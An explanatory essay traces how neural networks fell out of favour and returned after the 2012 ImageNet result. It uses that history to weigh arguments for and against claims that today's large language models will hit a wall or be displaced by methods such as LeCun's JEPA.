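# The neural network revival as an analogy in debates over the limits of current AI

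## How neural networks fell out of favour and returned

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, with connection strengths that a training procedure sets from data. Neural networks now run speech recognisers, image generators and chatbots. From the second half of the 1990s until about 2012, most researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs improve from examples) considered them unpromising and worked on other methods. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years neural networks had displaced those methods. People on both sides of the debate over whether today's AI systems are close to their limits now often cite this revival.

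### What a neural network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … It then outputs f(z), where f is a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is max(0, z), which is zero when the sum is negative. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits.

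The weights start out random. During training, the program runs on an example, measures the error E between its output and the right answer, and calculates the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is the rate at which E changes as that weight increases. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers E, from w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Backpropagation is the procedure for finding these slopes. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. Several groups found it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

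After training on enough examples, the layers between input and output hold features, meaning patterns in the input that help with the task. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a typical image network in which the first layer responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects. Engineers do not design these features. The review illustrates why features matter with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks a lot like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may look nearly identical. A program that tells them apart has to ignore pose and background but respond to small differences in shape. People can design features that do this, or the program can learn them,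 and much of the disagreement before 2012 was about which approach could work.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, trained in the way just described.

### The turn to support vector machines

Backpropagation created enthusiasm for neural networks in the late 1980s, and then progress stalled. Networks did well on small images such as digits but badly on larger, more complicated ones. Networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results, were very hard to train.

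The favoured rival to neural networks was the support vector machine. It starts from examples that someone has turned into lists of features, and it finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. A mathematical device called a kernel lets the boundary curve. The method came with a solid theory of how well a trained system should do on new examples, and its training problem has a single best solution that an algorithm can reliably find. Neural networks had neither advantage, and researchers also had technical objections to them. Data was also scarce, and Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, note that support vector machines and similar methods can often do better than deep learning on smaller data sets. However, people had to supply the features, which took considerable engineering skill and knowledge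 of the subject.

A remark in a paper on handwriting recognition is strong contemporary evidence of the low standing of neural networks in these years. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) recalled a finding that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the field's main venues, had pointed out in 2000. The term "neural networks" in a submission's title was "negatively correlated with acceptance". The correlations were positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (the last two are statistical techniques for reasoning with probabilities).

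The remark is second-hand and comes without figures. Prejudice among reviewers could explain the correlation, but so could a decline in the papers that still used the term. Still, the remark fits with what others remember. LeCun and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s, and that specialists in vision and speech ignored them. In the new prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) add that around 2012 the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

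These recollections come from the people who won, who have some reason to remember their opponents as blinkered. But Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time, later said she had seen them as a dusty museum piece. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes her, and its author recalls taking an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and getting the impression from the lecture and the textbook that neural networks were a backwater.

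Simard and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a belief among researchers that good results required "arcane black magic". They set out to show otherwise with a simple convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. It misread 0.4% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and they knew of no better result. The best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%. Neural networks were unfashionable even while they held the record on a well-known test, although it was a small and easy one.

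Neural networks also had commercial uses. By the late 1990s a system built around one of LeCun's convolutional networks was reading more than 10% of cheques in the United States, and Microsoft later deployed several handwriting and character readers of the same type.

### The Canadian programme

Some researchers carried on, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) mattered more than most funders. Sandusky (2024) describes its role in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, written for CIFAR. The institute had supported Hinton since 1987. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to launch a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. The programme's stated aim was to understand how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar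 ways. LeCun and Andrew Ng were among the early members. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

This account comes from the funder itself, and the *Nature* review that tells a similar story is by three researchers whom CIFAR supported, so the programme's importance may be somewhat overstated. The programme's scientific output is easier to check. Around 2006 members of the group published a way to train networks with many layers, which had been difficult. Each layer first learned, without labelled examples, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. Then the researchers added a final layer and trained the whole network with backpropagation. This "pre-training" worked very well for recognising digits and detecting pedestrians, especially when there were few labelled examples.

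Speech recognition came next. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for video games and do many calculations at once, let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster. In 2009 a pre-trained network set a record on a standard speech test with a small vocabulary, and by 2012 Android phones were using systems developed from it. Neural networks were therefore already succeeding before the contest that made them famous. LeCun and colleagues report that pre-training, the idea that had restarted the work, later proved necessary only for small data sets.

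### The 2012 ImageNet result

The contest depended on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images that had little to do with neural networks. Li and her team built it when, as she recalls, most researchers worked with tiny amounts of data and did not believe that more would help. From 2010 she and her colleagues ran a yearly competition on a subset of it, with roughly 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs named five categories for each test image, and the usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the five.

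The 2010 winner fed hand-designed descriptions of image patches to a support vector machine and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Another support vector machine won in 2011 with a slightly lower error. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, submitted the competition's first deep neural network, now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 16.4% for AlexNet, which still leaves a gap of about ten percentage points. AlexNet cut the error by about two fifths, a far larger improvement than the one between 2010 and 2011. The researchers said they had "almost halved" it.

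According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in structure from the networks LeCun had built in the 1990s, but it was much larger. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky trained it on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. LeCun could not have done the same in the 1990s, because no chip then was powerful enough and nobody had the labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues did use some newer techniques, including the max(0, z) function, which made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not simply memorise its examples. But they attributed the earlier failure of deep networks to having far too little labelled data and computation. They also wrote in 2012 that all their experiments suggested results would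 improve simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger data sets.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes 2012 as a turning point. Within months of Hinton and his students' win that year, Google bought their small company for $44 million. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost every team did. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% error of a trained human on the same task. It reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired the contest.

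Universities and conferences also took up deep learning. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations to focus on it. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that the conference became one of the three most influential in machine learning within a few years, though researchers who had done well under the older methods were slower to switch. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the computing power behind prominent training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. They argue that deep learning's success also changed how researchers judged methods, since they increasingly compared them using plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best.

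### The argument about today's systems

Large networks, large data sets and a great deal of computation also produced the AI systems whose limits are now debated. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It writes by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word and adding it to the text. Scaling means improving AI systems mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger models.

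Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program's attempts at a task are scored and its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Games suit this method because their scores can be computed automatically. A reasoning model is an LLM trained, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of working before answering. A wall claim is a claim that the current approach will soon stop improving, or that it cannot reach some stated ability however much developers scale it.

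Hardly anyone disputes that LLMs have improved a great deal, but people disagree about how far the improvement will go, and whether more computation, data and reinforcement learning will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters of scaling expect this, or at least think that nobody has found a good reason to rule it out. Sceptics think AGI needs something that scaling will not supply. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, argues that claims of imminent AGI rely on exams and puzzles much like those in the training data, and that the models fail when someone alters the puzzles. The column's own tests used an early version of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but this kind of argument remains common. Someone may also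 expect LLMs to go on improving for years and still deny that they will ever reach a particular ability, such as original scientific work. The meaning of "the current approach" is also unsettled, since developers keep adding new training methods.

Both sides cite the revival. In the overturned-consensus argument, supporters of scaling point out that most experts once judged neural networks a dead end and that more data and computing power proved them wrong. They conclude that today's claims of a wall in AI progress deserve little weight, however many experts make them. Sceptics making the displacement argument point out that support vector machines and hand-designed features were the sensible choice for years, with good theory and most of the field behind them, until an approach that few people were working on overtook them. Scaling is now the conventional wisdom, and sceptics argue that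 it could be overtaken too.

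## The case for discounting wall claims: experts were wrong about neural networks before

People who make the overturned-consensus argument often conflate two histories that are evidence of different mistakes. The first is the field's dismissal of neural networks before 2012. The second is the series of claims since 2012 that deep learning would never manage some particular task, many of which proved wrong within a few years. In the second period deep learning was already the standard method, so its critics were no longer defending an established rival, although doubts about scaling remained common.

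### Failed predictions since 2012

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relied on the later history in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would reach AGI by 2027. He argued mostly by extrapolation. He estimated how fast "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) had grown, and projected roughly another 100,000-fold increase in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He expected this to bring a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 (2019), which could barely string sentences together, to GPT-4.

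Aschenbrenner trusted the extrapolation over the sceptics because their earlier predictions had failed. Year after year, he wrote, sceptics had said that deep learning would not be able to do something and had quickly turned out to be wrong, and the lesson was that "you should never bet against deep learning". He listed three examples in a footnote. LeCun had said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about physical interactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had predicted walls after GPT-2 and again after GPT-3, and each time the next model got past them. The economist Bryan Caplan had bet that no AI would get an A on his exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, according to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*. Aschenbrenner chose the examples himself and did not count the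 predicted limits that had held.

Aschenbrenner relied more on this history when he discussed data. Developers call the text-prediction stage of training an LLM pre-training (a different procedure from the layer-by-layer pre-training of 2006). He noted that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a large public crawl of the web holds about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat the same text, but he cited research in which the benefit vanished after about 16 passes. He conceded that progress would level off without something new.

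He did give reasons to expect something new. Developers were putting money into methods that learn more from less text, and he compared ordinary pre-training to skimming a maths textbook, whereas a student would stop to try the problems and talk them over. But he based his final judgement on deep learning's record. For a decade it had managed to "crash through every supposed wall", and he expected it to get through this one too.

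Aschenbrenner had a stake in the answer. Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. It also reported that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the language models of the time.

### Andrew Ng and the bet on scale

Andrew Ng's letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024) gives a first-hand account of the period before 2012. Ng, an early member of the Canadian programme, later started Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. He recalls that scaling up neural networks was a controversial idea that put him on the fringe, and that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio advised him to work on new algorithms instead. His proposal to train networks on GPUs, which he presented at a conference the same year, was also controversial.

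Ng wrote this some sixteen years later, after events had supported his view. He also describes a narrower disagreement than the one between neural networks and support vector machines. Bengio had helped keep neural network research going, and he doubted only that making the networks bigger was the best use of Ng's time. His doubt was reasonable, since AlexNet needed some newer techniques as well as its size.

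Ng says a diagram by two Stanford colleagues, Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, did the most to convince him. He presented it at a CIFAR meeting in 2010 and calls it the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain. The same diagram appears in Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The program first learned K features from random, unlabelled patches of the photographs. Coates and colleagues tried four ways of learning the features: two small neural networks, K-means clustering, and a statistical relative of K-means. K-means clustering sorts the patches into K groups and uses the average of each group as a feature. The program then measured how well each patch of a photograph matched each feature, added up the measurements within each quarter of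 the photograph, and passed the resulting 4K numbers to a support vector machine, which picked the category.

The diagram plots accuracy on photographs held back from training against K, which ranges from 100 to 1,600. Accuracy rose with K for every feature-learning method tested. In the final test, the best version of K-means classified 79.6% of the photographs correctly, more than any previously published system.

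Ng drew the right conclusion about size, but the graph was thin support for a bet on giant neural networks. The models in it grew only by adding features to a single layer, over a 16-fold range. The best method of learning the features was not a neural network, and a support vector machine made the final decision. Coates and colleagues concluded that the number of features might matter more than the learning algorithm or the number of layers. The 2010 version of their paper had said only that it might matter as much. The blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010) discussed the work that December under the heading "The Deep Learning Killer". The results could be read as a reason to stop stacking layers, but two years later a network with eight layers won the ImageNet contest.

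Later evidence was better. Ng reports that his team at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, plotted model performance against model size on logarithmic scales and found a straight line, meaning that each tenfold increase in size brought the same proportional improvement.

Ng draws a different lesson than Aschenbrenner does. He advises readers to follow their convictions if they have data to support them, and he expects some ideas that many people doubt today to prove correct. He also says that upcoming ideas now excite him more than scaling does. His letter could encourage a researcher working on a rival to LLMs as much as one who wants to build a larger LLM.

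### Sutton and Gwern

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a longer pattern that the dismissal of neural networks fits, though it does not discuss the 1990s quarrel directly. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. In the sequence he saw recurring, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to do, but later the system stops improving. The breakthrough then comes from people who took the opposite approach and applied far more computation to search or learning. Sutton blamed this on researchers working as if the computation available to them were fixed, even though it gets exponentially cheaper.

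His examples include chess, where most researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game. When a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, they objected that brute force was not a general strategy. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on human knowledge even less. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features to neural networks, a shift that includes the 2012 ImageNet result.

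Sutton's claim that knowledge-heavy systems stop improving is itself a prediction of a wall, so his essay gives a reason to discount wall claims only for methods that keep improving as computation grows. Someone still has to show that LLMs are such a method, and Sutton now doubts it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for what range of problems the lesson holds.

The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks. Predicting text is an unexpectedly demanding training task. To predict the next word in a story about ice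 cream in a freezer, it helps to know that ice cream stays frozen there.

Gwern could also point to a measured trend. The loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a simple formula in the total computation C that went into training:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, it gives 1.24. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90. The formula contains no wall, but each further 10% cut in loss requires ten times as much computation as the one before. The formula also does not predict abilities. Gwern admitted that he did not know what a model with a lower loss would be able to do, and that he knew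 of nobody who did.

He wrote that everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that eminent people were still explaining in 2014, 2015 and 2016 why brute force could not work. They were wrong, and few of them admitted it. He included himself among the mistaken, having been highly sceptical of scaling when he became interested in AI in 2004. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* Gwern added that people had at first scoffed at GPT-3 too, and that the consensus had been disappointment.

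*The Scaling Hypothesis* also quotes two founders of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, said that people in machine learning had not believed in large neural networks. In his view, the ideas already existed, and the field lacked data, computation and the conviction that the combination would work. Greg Brockman recalled that his team kept waiting for a game-playing system to hit a wall, and it never seemed to. Both men were building a company based on this belief, but Sutskever had also acted on it before there was any money in it.

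### The argument in steps

With both histories in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before 2012 most machine-learning researchers believed that neural networks would never do much, and they were wrong.
2. They went wrong because they took the results of small networks, trained on little data, as a guide to what the method could do.
3. Since 2012 experts have often announced limits to deep learning, and later systems have often passed those limits within a few years.
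4. Experts who announce a wall today are reasoning in the same way.
5. When a way of reasoning has often failed, its conclusions deserve little weight.

Conclusion: today's wall claims deserve little weight, however many experts make them.

Ng and Sutskever give first-hand accounts of the period before 2012, Aschenbrenner cites the sceptics' failures after it, and Gwern uses both. Someone can accept all of this history and still reject the conclusion that wall claims should be discounted, if they think today's sceptics reason differently from the earlier ones.

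Even if every step holds, the conclusion is modest. Bayes' rule makes this clear. The odds that there is a wall, after experts have announced one, are

odds before the announcement × P(announcement | wall) / P(announcement | no wall)

Suppose someone thinks a wall is as likely as not. If experts would announce a wall 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there is none, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an announcement raises the probability of a wall from 50% to 75%. If they would announce one 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Gwern described a case of the second kind when he wrote that AI researchers' comments on AI risk were meaningless because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true.

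A bad record can at most make the experts' announcements worthless as evidence, which leaves everyone with whatever they had reason to believe before. It cannot show that there is no wall. Aschenbrenner's rule never to bet against deep learning goes further, and the extra support has to come from his trend lines. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* treats the poor record of AI prediction, on both the timing and the order of advances, as a reason for more uncertainty about when AGI will come. That seems right, and the same record should also lower confidence in forecasts of rapid progress.

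### Judging a method by its small-scale results

The argument is strongest when it rests on the particular mistake that the sceptics of the 1990s made. They were right that neural networks did worse than rival methods on many of the problems researchers could study at the time, but they wrongly assumed that the ranking would stay the same with far more data and computation.

A simple model shows how a ranking can reverse. Let two methods have error rates a·N^(−α) and b·N^(−β), where N is the amount of training data. If b is larger than a, the second method is worse when data is scarce. If β is also larger than α, the second method improves faster, and it catches up when

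N = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

Suppose the second method starts with twice the error and the exponents differ by 0.1. Then it catches up at N = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Anyone who tests the two methods on less than about a thousand times the starting amount will find the first one ahead every time, and could reasonably think the question is settled. These numbers are invented, but Gwern cites research on language tasks in which the curves do cross this way and the neural method eventually wins. The scale is also realistic for the revival, since AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network.

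Some people avoided the mistake by reasoning from hardware. Gwern cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that AI research had made little progress for lack of computing power. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to match lizards and mice in the 2010s and to rival people in the 2020s. He is one forecaster chosen in hindsight, but his forecast at least depended on something other than how well programs worked in 1998.

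Anyone who argues today that LLMs will always fail at a task because they fail at it now could be making the same error. Gwern describes it as looking at the flaws of existing systems and imagining that they will never go away. But the model of crossing curves doesn't show which method LLMs correspond to. They could also be the first method, which leads at the scales people have tried and later loses to one that improves faster.

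### Being wrong about one method

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made the main objection in reply to Aschenbrenner, whose account of deep learning's record he called misleading. He wrote that reasoning, data shortages and hallucinations (confident false statements) had been problems throughout, and that deep learning had not overcome them. He thought Aschenbrenner offered little beyond faith that researchers would solve the data shortage.

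One of Kannegieter's examples is out of date. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI score was 43% and people averaged 84%. Later systems, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far above 43%. However, he had said that the obstacles were not inherently unsolvable and that progress would need innovation as well as scale. Developers have since added new training methods, so the higher scores are hard to credit to scaling alone.

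The objection's logic does not depend on how any one example turned out. Experts who were wrong about neural networks in 1998 may be right about a different limit on a different system now. The history of neural networks even includes a limit that nobody will ever overturn. A single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, cannot report whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1, whatever its weights. To output 1 when only one input is 1, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, so their sum is greater than 2t. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0, which makes 2t at least as large as t. The sum is therefore greater than t, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Researchers got past this limit by adding a second layer of units, but it still holds for a single unit.

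Some of the experts now making wall claims were also right about neural networks. LeCun was right when most of the field was wrong, and he is the first name on Aschenbrenner's list of failed sceptics. Sutskever, whose record is as good as anyone's, has also made a wall claim. According to *The Future of AI* (ashishtele, 2024), he said in a talk that pre-training as developers know it will end, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of data. If a good record on neural networks is a reason to take someone's views seriously, his claim should be taken seriously too.

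The best reply drops the general rule about experts but keeps its account of their mistake. How far to discount a wall claim then depends on the reason given for it. If the reason is only that present systems fail at something, the history justifies a steep discount, because that inference has failed repeatedly and there is an explanation of why it fails. A proof, like the one about the single unit, should not be discounted, but it applies only to the exact system it describes. Claims that a specific input is running out fall in between. The revival depended on more data becoming available, so it gives little reason to dismiss worries about a data shortage. Aschenbrenner's own figures on web text are stronger evidence on that question than his list of mistaken sceptics.

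Gwern suggests asking people who are certain that AGI is far off whether they made written predictions of abilities like GPT-3's, and what specific task or number would change their minds. These questions help sort the claims, because a sceptic who can answer them has a theory that evidence could count against. Other sceptics' past errors are a poor reason to ignore that theory. The questions work equally well on people who expect scaling to succeed.

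A weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's may also survive the objection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed his friend Aschenbrenner's essay with readers in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*. When a reader asked how anyone could know that more scaling would keep adding intelligence, Aaronson answered that "we genuinely don't know". But he thought the success of language models was so surprising that the burden of proof is now on people who see no appreciable chance of AI becoming very dangerous soon. A sceptic can meet this standard by granting that scaling has a real chance of producing such AI, while still thinking it will probably fall short.

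## The case for expecting displacement: dominant methods have fallen before

According to the displacement argument, there is a real chance that something will replace LLMs as the dominant method in AI, as happened to support vector machines and other methods before them. A method's dominance shows only that it beats the alternatives people have developed so far, with the data and computers they have. There may be a better method that nobody has built yet.

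Someone can accept the displacement argument and still expect LLMs to improve for years, because a rival method could improve faster and replace them. A method that has hit a wall can also stay dominant if nobody has anything better.

Sceptics often add one of two claims. Some say that the success of LLMs is delaying their successor by drawing people and money away from other ideas. Others say that they, or the people they cite, once disagreed with the majority and turned out to be right. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the basic argument does not depend on either.

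### LeCun's forecast

LeCun, now the best-known advocate of the basic argument, thinks the industry has settled too early on one way of using neural networks. In November 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded a start-up, AMI Labs. Two months later he gave the New York Times an interview, which NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises and DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching* reprints. He said that many AI projects in past decades had seemed like a way forward but stalled. He also complained of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, where everyone has to work on the same thing, leaving little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long run.

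LeCun's technical objection is that LLMs cannot predict what their actions will do. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he traces this to the way they learn. An LLM handles uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible next word, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite. This is much harder for video, because even a black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. LeCun says that nobody knows how to calculate a useful probability distribution over all possible frames, and that cutting video into word-like pieces and training a giant model on them does not work very well.

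He proposes to predict something simpler than the frame itself. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a neural network called an encoder turns an observation x into a description s(x) that can leave out unpredictable details. A second network, the predictor P, estimates the description of a related observation y, such as a later part of the same video. Training reduces the error

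D = ‖P(s(x)) − s(y)‖²

LeCun compares this to the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume, which works without tracking individual molecules. One difficulty is collapse, in which the encoder gives the same description to everything. The predictor is then always right and D is zero, but the system has learned nothing, so the training must include something to prevent this.

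A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. In JEPA, it predicts the next description of the situation from the present one and an action the system is considering. The system can plan by trying sequences of actions in the model and choosing one whose predicted result is close to the goal. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, a video system released in June 2025, as a published example of the approach.

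LeCun's own account gives a reason to be cautious about his forecasts. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before LLMs took off, because he believed a system that could do video could do everything. He told Manyika he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He had the right general idea, learning by prediction, but was wrong about where it would succeed first.

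He also conceded in Seoul that word prediction excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He saw a gap in physical tasks, saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. If he is right, a successor might take over in robotics first while LLMs remain dominant in coding for some time. The neural network revival also spread in stages, from speech and images to language.

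Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, was one of two people in the New York Times interview who disagreed with LeCun. He agreed that today's technology does not lead to true intelligence, but said that LLMs are increasingly useful in lucrative work such as coding and that LeCun's newer methods are unproven. These objections don't affect the general argument for displacement, but they weaken the case for JEPA as the successor, where LeCun most needs support.

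LeCun claims that mistakes pile up as tasks get longer. In the simplest version of that claim, a system that gets each step wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, a company that tracks model performance, replied that progress is not slowing down and that models can now try many options before settling on one. If checking catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. LeCun's claim therefore depends on how well a system can notice its own errors, and the recent gains in mathematics and programming favour Krishnan on that question. But rapid progress cannot rule out displacement, because a rival method may progress faster.

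LeCun's forecast is easier to check because he has put dates on it. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025 he expected a new paradigm of AI architectures to emerge within three to five years. According to Vulcan Post, he said the LLM paradigm had a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". That sets a deadline of January 2030, but the qualification could make the outcome hard to judge, because LeCun already describes systems that generate many answers and pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". A fair test would be whether the leading systems in 2030 are still built around a network trained first to predict text.

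His other forecasts are more cautious. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. In September, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), he said in Paris that AI superior to humans would not appear in the next three years. These forecasts are only just compatible, because developers would have to abandon LLMs as the core of their systems by 2030 in favour of a method that, a year later, might at best have persuaded researchers that it leads to human-level AI.

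### How success can crowd out a successor

Llion Jones helped displace a dominant method when he co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's LLMs. The standard design for text had been the recurrent network, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer instead compares the words of a passage with one another directly.

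At the TED AI conference in San Francisco, VentureBeat reported, Jones recalled researchers endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains just before the transformer made that work seem irrelevant. He asked how much time they would have spent on it if they had known what was coming, and he worries that people refining transformers are in the same position. People dispute whether a change of design within deep learning counts as a new paradigm, but the researchers lost years of work either way.

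Jones compared the field to a search program that exploits what it has already found, explores too little, and so gets stuck on a mediocre answer. In his account, investors want returns, researchers fear that someone else will publish first, and even people on salaries of a million dollars a year feel they must prove their worth with safe projects. He also said the technology is so good that it has "stopped us from looking for better". He thinks work on transformers will bring a lot of value in the coming years, but said there are now enough people and resources to explore much more as well. He has an interest in saying so, since he co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that recruits researchers by offering them freedom to explore.

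LeCun said in Paris that the companies are all in a trench, competing over the performance of LLMs, and that none can leave the dominant approach for fear of falling behind. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a computer scientist who recently co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, said that a new method will almost certainly perform worse than the old one at first. Large laboratories, he said, are too committed to their products to accept a period when things get worse. Firms have to decide whether to fund a new method before its learning curve crosses the old one's, when even a method that would win with a thousand times more data or computation is still a bad product.

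A small calculation shows how much the number of explorers could matter. Suppose a better method exists, and that each group looking outside the main approach has a chance q of finding it in a given year. With n groups looking for T years, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^(nT)

If q is 2%, a single group has about an 18% chance of success in ten years, while twenty groups have about a 98% chance. The numbers are made up and the groups would not be independent, but the delay could clearly be long. The formula also assumes that a better method exists. If none does, the chance is zero however many groups look. So crowding out cannot show that a successor is coming, but it can weaken a common reply to the displacement argument, that someone would have beaten LLMs by now if anyone could.

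François Chollet, who created the ARC abstract puzzles, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said that OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the hype around LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He believed that progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many people in the field, because they were exploring more directions.

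Chollet did not say how he arrived at five to ten lost years. ChatGPT was less than two years old at the time, so the figure is mostly a forecast that resources will stay misdirected. It also leaves out the money, students and faster chips that LLMs attracted. A rival method can use all three, just as the neural network revival used chips made for video games.

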